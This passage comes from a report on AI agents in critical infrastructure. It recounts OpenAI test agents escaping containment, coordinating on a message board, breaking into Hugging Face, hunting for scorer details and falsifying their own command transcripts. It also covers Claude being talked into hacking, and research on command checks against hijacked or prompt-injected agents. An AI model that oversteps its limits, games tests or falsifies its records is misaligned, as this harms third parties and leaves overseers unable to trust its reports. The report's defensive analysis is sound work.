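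The attacker also had to get past the model's training. Claude at first warned that the requests looked malicious but eventually complied, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic later banned the accounts. A provider that sees the prompts can cut off an attacker this way, but nobody can when the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

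Attackers seem to have had less success when they let AI work without human direction. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an AI workflow aimed at more than 460 targets. According to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, which summarises the study, the workflow's autonomous campaigns did not fully compromise any of their targets. Unit 42 still regarded the workflow as proof that an attack could run from start to finish without a person, and thought that the safeguards on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had probably hindered the attacker.

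### Seven hundred agents with no orders to attack

The Hugging Face incident involved much less human direction. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the later attack on Hugging Face, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

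Each agent was supposed to work alone, without uncontrolled access to the internet, but containment failed. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

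Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to look for a way round the rules.

The published accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the test answers. A Hugging Face employee, quoted by Fortune (2026) in July, likewise said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded a month later that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce any flag without doing the task, but expected the scorer to check how they got it. They were seeking records of other test runs that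 might show how to pass this check.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, although that reasoning is an imperfect guide. Many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI had never implemented the check that worried them.

### How the agents organised themselves

One agent took on the role of coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board during its active periods, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing it or vetoing another agent's action. These did not always work, and some projects broke down in conflict.

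Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the other agents. Others recruited volunteers by pressuring agents that were about to run out of computing budget. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

Sharing discoveries also made the attack grow quickly. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and a second agent confirmed it and posted the method. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for some hours, more than 90% took part. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but treated helping the group as more important.

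The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after the first of these commands, they had administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. One agent drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went live.

OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. The incident supports this, with some reservations. People had assigned the agents hacking tasks, switched off safeguards and paid for an enormous amount of computing. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, ended around the start of 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. METR could not establish why the runs ended. A criminal group would have to obtain capable models and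 pay to keep thousands of agents running.

OpenAI says its commercial products would have behaved much better. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they are weak evidence of how the models would behave for attackers, who would choose their own instructions.

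### Detection and response

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation. Only then, a week after the attack ended, did OpenAI learn what its agents had done. It stopped the tests, began rebuilding the affected systems and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the research model.

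OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken over an internal service. They made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

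Signs of hacking may have looked normal because ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack things. Similarly, the stoppage at the smaller Polish heat plant looked like a contractor's mistake.

The agents also tampered with the records of their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the examples were small tests, though more extensive falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. That is hard to reconcile with METR's evidence, because METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. A utility that wanted to know what its agent had done would be safer relying on a record made by the pump controller than on the agent's own log.

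METR's investigation has limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and METR says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR says it withheld nothing else important to the conclusions.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

Some human attackers are using AI to prepare for attacks on industrial equipment, which the intrusion at Hugging Face did not involve. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published on 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that unnamed actors are using AI to write scripts that pose as monitoring tools and can read and change what is stored in Siemens controllers. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and food.

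The agencies think the actors are studying these sites and testing their tools so they can cause disruption later. They list possible consequences, such as damaged equipment, but do not report that any have occurred. They describe a modest role for AI, which helps people write and improve scripts faster and with less expertise. People apparently still choose the targets and the timing.

The actors look for controllers that are reachable from the internet, run outdated software or have default logins. Owners may not know their equipment is exposed if a contractor or service provider set up the remote connection. Some of the targeted models are safety controllers, and an attacker who altered one might disable the protection as well as the process it protects.

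The agencies suggest detecting such activity by looking for changes that have no matching work order. That works well at a plant where engineers rarely change anything, but an AI agent that adjusts the pumps every hour would make hundreds of changes a month without a work order. A hijacker's commands could be hard to distinguish from these.

### The four conditions

| Condition | Monterrey | Hugging Face | Siemens controllers |
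|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | AI searched the office network, but the industrial login held | Agents broke into an outside company without orders | Actors reached exposed controllers |
| Authority over machinery | Attempted but not obtained | No machinery involved | Scripts could read and change controller data |
| Shared component | One utility's platform | A service used by many AI developers | The same controller families at many sites |
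| Physical effect despite protections | None | None | None reported |

Neither intrusion involved hijacking an agent that already controlled equipment. In Monterrey, a person with criminal aims used AI as a tool and came close to machinery. At Hugging Face, many agents acted autonomously with no attacker behind them, and the target was a software company.

The message board may show how agents could be hijacked, since OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the reasons its models abandoned their assigned goal. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent rather than an outsider. If agents at many utilities read a shared message channel, an attacker who could write to it might redirect several of them at once. But the agents at Hugging Face had a reason to cooperate, because many had the same kind of impossible task. An agent running a working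 pump on a clear schedule might ignore such a message.

Large numbers of agents would also help an attacker who wanted to reach many sites. If 700 agents each tried to enter a different utility, with a 1% chance of success, seven would get in on average. If one of those seven then posted a method that worked on a common type of controller, every agent whose target used that controller would have a better chance, much as one discovery on 11 July drew hundreds of agents into Hugging Face. The agents would still have to overcome the protections at each plant.

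## Checking a grid command's physical effect before it is sent

If a utility checks what each command would do to the equipment, it doesn't have to tell a hijacker's commands from an agent's usual work. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a check of this kind for AI agents that operate power grids. Rafy designed it on the assumption that an attacker may already control the agent's requests.

### The agent proposes and a separate program decides

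In Rafy's example of an attack, a tampered work order tells an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line to clear a fault code. The command is in the right format, and the agent has permission to give it. But the line's power then shifts to other lines and may overload them, or part of the network may lose its supply.

In TwinGridShield, the agent holds no credentials for the equipment. It can only propose an action from a fixed list: change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off some of the load, or do nothing. A separate program, which contains no language model, checks that the proposal names real equipment and uses permitted numbers. It then applies the command to a simulated copy of the grid in its current state and calculates the new power flows. The release rule is

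G(x, a) = 1[valid form] × 1[predicted state is safe]

where

- G is 1 if the program releases the command and 0 if it blocks it;
- x is the current state of the grid, including its load, generation, connections and equipment limits;
- a is the proposed command;
- each 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The predicted state is safe if it meets four requirements:

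- the network stays in one piece and the power-flow equations have a solution;
- no line carries more than its rating;
- every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output;
- the load cut off stays within one limit for the whole network and another for critical customers.

When the program blocks a command, it lists the limits the command would have broken and refers the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

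The wording that misled the agent doesn't affect the check, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising it. But the attacker can still make the agent send any command the check allows, such as one that runs an expensive generator when a cheaper one would be enough.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid out of the safe set, given three assumptions:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the check.
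2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the check releases.
3. The simulation exactly predicts every quantity that the safety limits refer to.

The first two assumptions depend on ordinary security. The attackers in Poland logged in to substation controllers directly, so their commands would not have passed through a check on an agent's proposals. The third is never exactly true of a real grid, so the value of the check depends on how much the errors matter.

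### Why the test found no unsafe releases

Rafy tested the check on a standard model grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. In 500 trials that represented an attack, a random generator proposed 421 unsafe commands. Rafy compared four ways of handling the same proposals:

| Method | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| Carry out every command | 421 |
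| Check only the command's form | 421 |
| Block text that contains known signs of an attack | 210 |
| Check the predicted physical effect | 0 |

Checking each command's format made no difference because every unsafe command was correctly formatted. The text filter caught attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions or impersonated someone in authority. It missed disguised instructions and those planted in a procedure the agent had looked up.

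The zero shows only that the program follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges. Rafy used the same simulation, with the same line ratings and limits, to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones to release. Unless there was a programming error, the program would therefore block every command labelled unsafe.

The attack was also artificial. No language model took part, and Rafy set the random generator to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time. The 421 unsafe proposals result from that setting, so they don't measure how often an attacker could hijack a real agent.

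The same check can also catch ordinary mistakes. In another 500 trials with no attack, the generator proposed 40 unsafe commands, and the check blocked all of them. It did not block any safe commands in either set of trials.

### When the simulation is wrong

Rafy then made the "real" grid differ from the one in the simulation. In one set of trials, the load at each connection point differed from the measured load by a random amount, up to the percentage shown below. In the other, every line's actual capacity was lower than its recorded rating. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the check accepted.

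| Size of the error | Wrong loads | Line ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads do less harm than errors in the line ratings because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out. The rating errors are all in the same direction. If the records say that a line can carry 100 MW but the true limit is 80 MW, the check will approve any command that puts 90 MW on it.

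A utility could set the check to use lower ratings than its records show. Ratings 20% lower would have removed the error in the last row, but if the records were right, the check would block many safe commands. The utility would also have to pay for capacity it couldn't use.

A shared check could fail at many sites together. If one supplier sold ten utilities the same program and overestimated their line ratings in the same way, an attacker who got a harmful command past the check at one utility would have a good chance of doing so at the others.

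Rafy's simulation also leaves out voltage and considers only one command at a time. Checking commands to some machines takes less prediction, because it needs no model of a whole network. *APEXA* (2026) describes AI agents at a synchrotron, a research machine that produces intense X-rays. Before any motor moves, fixed code checks the limit switches, the permitted range, the size of the move, the speed and how long the motor will run. Someone has to set these limits correctly for the checks to work.

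### False readings can deceive the agent and the check together

An attacker can also falsify the measurements that a physical check uses. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studied this on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The agent asks to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The check must block any request that would raise the voltage more than 5% above normal. Both the agent and the check rely on data that the installations send through a vendor's cloud service.

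When an attacker controlled that service and sent carefully chosen false readings, a check that simulated voltages approved 95% of unsafe requests, even though it included standard tests for bad data. With accurate readings, it would have rejected 99% of the same requests.

Xia's solution adds readings from four customers' electricity meters, which reach the operator by a separate route. For each meter, the new check requires

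y + Δv ≤ Vmax

where

- y is the voltage that the meter reports;
- Δv is the rise that the simulation predicts from the command;
- Vmax is the highest permitted voltage.

Suppose false readings make the voltage look like 102% of normal when it is 104%, and a command would raise it by 2 percentage points. The original check predicts 104% and approves the command. The new check starts from the meter's 104%, predicts 106% and rejects it. If a command passes, the new check first applies a quarter or half of the change and compares the response with the prediction.

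This reduced unsafe approvals to 3.1%, but the check also rejected 22% of safe requests, up from 3%. Xia had chosen safe requests that came within 1% of the voltage limit, so a utility should see fewer false rejections in ordinary operation.

Xia's first version of the new check calculated Δv partly from the installations' reported output. An attacker who knew this got 87% of unsafe requests past the check by tailoring false readings. Calculating Δv from the operator's own settings instead reduced this to 20%. Separate meters alone were not enough, because the attacker could still influence another number in the calculation.

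Mistakes in a utility's records were harder to catch than false readings. Most grids use three phases, or sets of wires, and a solar installation is sometimes listed on the wrong one. In these cases, the original check approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new one approved 12%. The separate meters helped less because their phase labels came from the same faulty records.

### Why the agent shouldn't decide whether to check

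Xia also tested three Claude models as the agent. Reading the independent meters was optional, but the models did it in at least 89% of runs, and none of their decisions under the false readings broke the voltage limit. But when the data included a note that verification was not required, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none.

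In a later experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call Xia's check as an optional tool. They nearly always called it, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. This might suggest that a well-behaved agent can decide for itself when to check.

A hijacked agent may skip the check, however. Xia also ran a simple script that never called it. When the check was optional, the script broke the limit in all 52 unsafe cases with false readings. When the check was compulsory, the equipment refused every request from the script, including the safe ones. A compulsory check makes little difference when the agent is careful, but it can stop an agent that an attacker has told to skip the check.

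### Sequences of commands and the attack that does nothing

TwinGridShield blocks any command whose predicted result is unsafe, which can prevent recovery when the grid is already in an unsafe state. For example, if two lines are overloaded and relieving them takes three commands, the grid would still be unsafe after the first, so TwinGridShield blocks that command.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, looked for a rule that allows repairs without letting an attacker make the grid's condition worse. Their check also simulates each command first, and allows it if no additional line becomes overloaded and no existing overload gets noticeably worse.

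A simpler rule that allowed any step reducing the total overload could let an attacker concentrate the strain on a chosen line. For example, if two lines are each 10 units over their limits, a command might change the overloads to 19 and 0.1 units. The rule would allow this command because the total falls from 20 to 19.1, even though the overload on one line nearly doubles.

The researchers compared the rules on a small simulated grid. The first column of results covers 120 attempts by a language model to repair overloads, and the second covers 120 separate attacks meant to concentrate the overload.

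| Rule for allowing a step | Successful repairs (of 120) | Attacks allowed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| The grid must be fully safe afterwards | 0 | Not reported |
| The total overload must not rise beyond a small allowance | 96 | 43 |
| No new line may become overloaded | 113 | 11 |
| No new line may become overloaded, and none may get noticeably worse | 120 | 0 |

In the repair tests, these proposals came from a real language model, unlike Rafy's. But the check and the "live" grid used the same simulator, so the predictions were always exact. The results are therefore a good comparison of the rules, but they don't show how any of them would perform if the line ratings were wrong.

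The "noticeably worse" rule also leaves a gap, because it lets an overload grow by 5% in each step to allow for coarse controls. Over eight steps, the overload could grow by a factor of 1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48, so a line that began 10 MW over its limit could end nearly 15 MW over. Comparing the overload after each step with the original one, as well as the previous one, would close this gap.

An attacker can also exploit the rule through what Zhou and colleagues call a stall attack, in which the hijacked agent keeps sending tiny changes that are each permissible but don't clear the overload. The researchers report no successful attacks in 60 runs that included stalls. They counted an attack as successful only if it left the grid worse than doing nothing would have, or if the system reported a repair that hadn't happened. They measured whether the grid recovered separately.

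By that definition, a stall counts as a failed attack even if the line stays overloaded. On a real grid, a relay would eventually disconnect the line, and the power it was carrying would then strain other lines. A check that only tests whether each command is acceptable cannot prevent this. The check also needs a deadline, after which a person or a simpler controller takes over from the agent.

### False claims passed between agents

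A utility may divide the work among several agents, and an attacker who hijacks one might mislead the rest. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) studied a chain of three agents. The first forecasts demand and renewable output, the second estimates voltages, and the third, a very small language model, controls batteries and limits wind and solar output. Each agent treats the others' messages as fact.

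GridAnchor compares every message with measurements and a simplified model of the grid. If a claim looks false, it substitutes a more plausible value and reruns the later agents. If the final command still looks wrong, it changes the command by the smallest amount that should keep voltages within limits.

The researchers inserted errors such as wrong units, reversed signs and old data. In one case, a unit error in the third agent's command raised the voltage to 6.7% above normal, past the 5% limit. With GridAnchor, the voltage after the same step was 4.3% above normal. Over 16 simulated test days, GridAnchor kept every voltage within limits, compared with 0.07% of voltages outside them without protection.

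Simpler methods of detecting false messages performed almost as well as GridAnchor when the researchers combined them with the same corrections. A filter that ignored the messages and corrected only the final commands was also enough to prevent every violation, but it discarded 50.0 MWh of renewable energy, compared with GridAnchor's 32.7 MWh. Checking the messages therefore saved energy, and it also helped to identify the faulty agent.

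This fits another result from the same study, in which only three of 257 errors inserted into the first two agents led to an unsafe command. Most unsafe commands began with errors in the third agent.

Bahi and Masrur tested only mistakes, not attacks. GridAnchor mostly missed old messages that were consistent with one another, which suggests that an attacker could get past it by replaying genuine data from earlier. An attacker might also tailor false claims to get past the verifier, much as Xia tailored false readings.

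### Two hundred safe commands that are unsafe together

Even a perfect check at every site can miss an attack that uses many sites. Suppose 200 factories each have a large battery and an agent from the same vendor. Each site's physical check correctly finds that the local lines can handle a 20 MW change. An attacker who has taken over the vendor's service makes all 200 batteries start charging at full power at the same moment.

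The combined change is 200 × 20 MW = 4,000 MW, or 4 GW. On the 300 GW example grid, the frequency would start to fall at about 0.08 Hz per second. The extra load is larger than continental Europe's historical reserve of 3,000 MW, though load shedding would probably still prevent a blackout on a large grid.

All 200 checks were calculated correctly, but each was based on the assumption that the rest of the grid would stay as it was, and a 20 MW change is tiny for a grid of that size. Better line ratings or separate meters at each site would not help, because each check would still leave out what the other 199 sites are about to do.

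The change would also last, because the batteries would keep charging until they were full or someone stopped them. ENTSO-E (2012) distinguishes imbalances that disappear within minutes from lasting ones, such as the loss of a power station, which reserves must cover for as long as the imbalance persists.

The location of commands matters as well as their total effect. In *From Caveman to COBA*, Abukhousa, Raymaker and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who controls solar inverters at 20 places on a model grid of the Hawaiian island of Oahu. Every command stayed within the inverters' ratings, and voltages stayed within limits. When the available solar power at those places equalled 30% of local demand, the attacker could overload a chosen transmission line by sending different commands to different places. At that level of solar power, sending the same command everywhere loaded the line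 to at most 81% of its rating.

Abukhousa and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the grid and precise control of every inverter. They also left out protective relays and operators' responses, so their percentages are not predictions for the real island. But the study shows why a limit on total megawatts would not be enough and why someone also has to check where the changes happen.

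### Who could limit the combined change

The simplest limit on a group of sites would be

|ΔP1 + ΔP2 + … + ΔPn| ≤ L

where

- ΔP1, ΔP2 and so on are the changes in power at the individual sites within one minute;
- n is the number of sites;
- L is the largest combined change that the grid operator will accept in that minute.

If L is 1,000 MW, 50 of the 200 batteries could start in the first minute, and all of them would be running by the fourth. This would give operators some time to bring in more generation or stop the remaining batteries.

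The vendor is well placed to enforce the limit because it already sees all of its own commands. This would help against a faulty agent, but not against someone who controls the vendor's service. *Batteries and the British Energy System* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for electric cars, in which chargers make the fastest decisions, a site or local network manages its own constraints, and a company called an aggregator coordinates many vehicles. The aggregator can see the combined change, but in the battery example the attacker has taken over this layer and could switch the limit off.

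A local network operator could instead give each customer a range within which its power may vary. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026) calculates ranges that keep the local network within its limits. Setting each customer's range separately leaves some capacity unused. In the study's simulations, coordinating the ranges of 30% of customers increased the total range by about 25% on average. These ranges address overloaded local lines, but 200 sites on different local networks could still disturb the whole grid's frequency.

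The national or regional grid operator is best placed to set L, because it knows how much reserve is available. It could run a service that gives each site permission before a large change. That service would be another shared component, so an attacker might take it over or shut it down. The service would be safer if it could only withhold permission and each site still ran its own check.

Each battery's local controller could instead limit how fast its power changes, which needs no central service during operation. At 1 MW per minute each, the 200 batteries together could add at most 200 MW per minute and would take 20 minutes to reach 4 GW. If nobody can change the limit remotely, an attacker would have to defeat it at each site. Batteries that support the grid by responding within seconds to a change in frequency would need an exception. Their controllers could measure the frequency themselves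 and allow fast power changes only in the direction that brings it back to normal.

Grid operators already use such limits for ordinary market activity. When many power stations change their output at the same scheduled time, the grid's frequency can drift even when nobody makes a mistake. After large deviations in January 2019, a task force concluded in ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) that the market lacked effective incentives or control tools to prevent them. ENTSO-E's annual reports now cover operators' ramping requirements, which limit how quickly power may change.

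A regulator could require vendors to accept such limits. Britain plans to bring companies that remotely control large electrical loads under its cybersecurity rules for essential services. The Regulatory Policy Committee puts the threshold at a potential total of 300 MW, so the vendor in the example would be well above it. The UK government's *Large load controllers* describes a case where malware disables such a company's systems and demand suddenly drops. It argues that the rules would have required the company to manage the risk and warn regulators and grid operators early.

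These duties concern security and reporting, not how much load may change at once. The threshold also applies to each company separately, so fourteen companies that each controlled 290 MW would fall below it. If they all used the same software, one flaw could give an attacker control of 4 GW.

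## Security measures that keep one compromise from reaching many sites

Limiting how fast each battery may change its power helps even after an attacker has taken over a vendor's service. Other measures give an attacker less to take over, or give staff more time to respond. Government agencies recommended many of them in three documents published between December 2025 and May 2026, but operators don't have to follow the recommendations.

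### What the agencies recommend

CISA and eight partner agencies issued principles for AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The agencies ask operators to learn the risks, consider whether simpler technology would be enough, test AI away from live equipment and plan for its failure.

CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* on 29 April 2026, co-written with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, being inside a network is not enough to give a user or device access, and defenders plan as if an intruder has already got in. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, but any plant can use it.

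Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which gives guidance on agents built around language models. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

| | CISA and partners, December 2025 | CISA and partners, April 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 |
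|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in plants and utilities | Industrial networks, with no discussion of AI | Language-model agents, mainly in ordinary IT |
| Language models and safety | They "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions | Not covered | Agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| Human oversight | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved | Name in advance the people who may disconnect systems | Designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent |
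| Fail-safe state | Conventional automation or manual control takes over | Each network zone can run without outside connections | The agent stops and asks a person |

The December principles keep language models out of safety decisions because the models may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false answers. Operators still have to work out what counts as a safety decision, since an hourly pump setting that seems to affect only cost can also drain a tank.

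If an agent controlling pumps stops to ask for help, its last settings stay in force while the tanks keep filling or emptying. The advice that an uncertain agent should stop and ask therefore better suits office tasks such as answering email, where the messages can wait. Machinery needs a fallback that keeps working, so CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which conventional automation takes over from the AI.

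### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. It limits the second condition, authority over machinery. In the pumping example, the agent's account could be allowed to change the speed of three pumps at each utility, within a set range, but have no access to the controllers' programs, passwords or alarm limits. CISA and its co-authors describe permissions for individual values inside a controller, so that an account could read a tank level but not change it.

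Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from misusing the ones it needs for its job. An agent allowed to run three pumps can still run them at the wrong time. People can also use an agent to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent broad access to its computers to install security updates. An employee outside the IT team, who isn't permitted to delete the firewall logs, asks the agent to install an update and also "clean up" those logs. The agent's permissions allow it to delete them, and it does.

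Many industrial devices can't enforce permissions. Most OT networks operate without authentication, according to CISA, so a controller may execute any correctly formed command it receives. Segmentation, which divides a network into zones, is therefore often the main defence. Firewalls block most traffic between zones, and remote users have to log in through one closely monitored computer. This can stop an intruder in the office network from reaching the pumps (the second condition) and an intruder at one site from reaching the next (the third).

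Segmentation can fail when staff misconfigure firewalls, allow too much traffic through them, or carry malware between networks on a USB stick. In Poland, the attackers took over the firewalls themselves. But segmentation can still give defenders more time to respond. The SANS Institute, a US security training organisation, says that intrusions reported by Dragos were slower, more noticeable and easier to manage in well-structured networks.

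An agent may also need a path through the boundary to do its job. The pumping agent reads email on one side and sends settings to the other, so the firewall has to let its commands through. Segmentation would stop an attacker who sent commands from the mail server, but not one who got the agent to send them.

A plant can remove this weakness with a data diode, a device whose hardware lets information travel in only one direction, for example because one side has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver. An outside agent can then analyse the plant's readings, but no command can come back through the link. Both CISA documents favour designs in which the plant pushes data out. Ordinary software can enforce the same one-way flow for less money, but an intruder who controls the software may be able to reverse it.

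An agent behind a data diode can only advise. A person has to enter the settings it recommends, and may accept whatever it suggests. Software updates also need another way in. If staff bring them on USB sticks, they create what CISA and its co-authors call a significant way for attackers to enter isolated systems.

### Separate keys and signed messages

If every machine has its own secret key, an attacker who steals one key can impersonate only that machine. Separate keys therefore weaken the third condition, a shared component. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own keys and an entry in a trusted register, and other systems to refuse any agent or key not in the register. An operator could then remove a suspect agent from the register without stopping the others. CISA and its partners want logs to distinguish an AI system's actions from those of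 staff and ordinary software, which would make a hijacking easier to trace.

But a shared service still has to issue and check the keys. The Unitree G1 EDU robots each had a separate key, but the company's cloud service unlocked any of them for anyone with an account. Shark's vacuums had separate certificates, but the company's cloud let anyone with one vacuum's certificate command others.

Plants also have good reasons to keep some shared access. An operator can't spend ten minutes recovering a password while a tank overflows. CISA and its co-authors call emergency access non-negotiable and suggest special accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. An attacker who obtained one of these accounts would have the broad access that the other measures are meant to prevent.

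Digital signatures protect messages and software. The sender uses a private key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the message, the check fails. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends signing agents' authorised commands. CISA generally prefers signatures to full encryption in plants, partly because an expired certificate need not interrupt communication if the messages remain readable.

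Signing updates makes it harder for an attacker to get into a machine by intercepting an update on its way there. It doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the vendor's signing system, because the malicious update will carry a valid signature. A signature also doesn't show that a command is sensible, since a hijacked agent would sign its harmful commands with its own genuine key.

### Sending an update to a few machines first

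Staging means that a vendor updates a small part of a fleet, waits, and updates the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This keeps a bad update from reaching every machine at once. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a different kind of gradual deployment, in which a single agent gets more access and independence in steps.

Suppose a vendor with 10,000 machines sends an update to 1% of them and waits two days before updating the rest. If a fault appears in that time, the vendor can stop the rollout with only 100 machines affected. But a backdoor that stays dormant for more than two days would go unnoticed, and the vendor would install it on all 10,000.

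The average number of machines exposed is

E = q · f · N + (1 − q) · N

where

- E is the average number of machines that receive the bad update;
- q is the chance that the fault shows during the wait;
- f is the share of machines updated first;
- N is the number of machines.

A vendor with 10,000 machines might try an update on 100 of them first. If the trial has a 90% chance of revealing a bad update, the expected number of machines that receive one is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090. Nearly all of this comes from the one case in ten in which the trial shows nothing. Trying the update on only ten machines would reduce the expected number to 1,009, while raising the chance of detection to 99% would reduce it to 199. So the vendor gains much more from making the trial better at revealing faults than from making it smaller.

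A larger and longer trial is more likely to reveal accidental faults. If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each machine each day, a two-day trial on 100 machines has about an 18% chance of revealing it, while a week-long trial on 500 machines has about a 97% chance. But if the update also fixes a security flaw, the other 9,500 machines in a fleet of 10,000 keep that flaw during the week-long trial.

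A trial of an update may not reveal a backdoor, because its author can choose when it activates. Testers can set a machine's clock forward to check for a trigger date, but a message or an unusual sensor reading could trigger it instead. An attacker who controls the update server could also skip the trial and send the update to everyone. Owners can guard against this by holding updates at their own site for a few days, which many plants already do because they install updates only during planned maintenance.

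The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping earlier software versions so that operators can restore one that worked. This helps only if the machine can still load software, and some of the ruined controllers in Poland could not.

### Limiting the number of commands

A rate limit restricts how many commands an agent or service may send in a given time. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests limiting agents' use of computing resources, partly to disrupt malicious activity, and the same idea works for commands to equipment. A rate limit slows an attack's spread from site to site and may leave enough time to avoid lasting physical effects, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

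Suppose a service controls 10,000 machines and may send at most 100 shutdown commands a minute. An attacker would need 100 minutes to stop them all. If staff cut the connection after 30 minutes, only 3,000 machines would have stopped. With no limit, all 10,000 might stop before anyone noticed.

Like the limits on the batteries, this limit works only if the attacker can't change it. It also has to allow for storms and other emergencies, when operators may need to send many commands quickly. It does little against harm that takes only one command, such as emptying a tank by leaving a valve open overnight.

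### Safety systems and the Triton attack

A safety instrumented system addresses the fourth condition because it can shut down a process regardless of what an agent has ordered. CISA and its co-authors advise operators to put it in a separate network zone, so that an intruder who controls the process can't also disable the safety system.

In 2017, attackers got into a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. From there they installed malware now known as Triton or Trisis on the controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block such changes, but someone had left it in the programming position.

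The altered controllers then detected an internal fault and shut the plant down safely. Staff investigated and found the malware. FireEye, a security company that responded to the incident, concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while working on a way to do physical damage. Without that mistake, the plant might have kept running with protection the attackers could switch off.

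The Triton attack shows that running a safety system on separate hardware is not enough to isolate it. The plant had a dedicated safety system, but people could reprogram it over a network that the attackers had reached. Turning the controller's key to the position that blocks remote reprogramming would have cost nothing, although engineers would have had to visit the controller for each change. CISA and its co-authors suggest that a plant consider stopping production at once if it detects an intruder in its safety network, because that would limit the harm to lost money.

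Safety systems also protect people and equipment better than they protect service. If an attacker repeatedly pushes a water pump past its limit, the safety system will stop the pump each time, and those stops may leave the town without water. A physical check on commands, like those described earlier, can block such orders before the safety system has to act.

### Human approval, stopping the agent and running by hand

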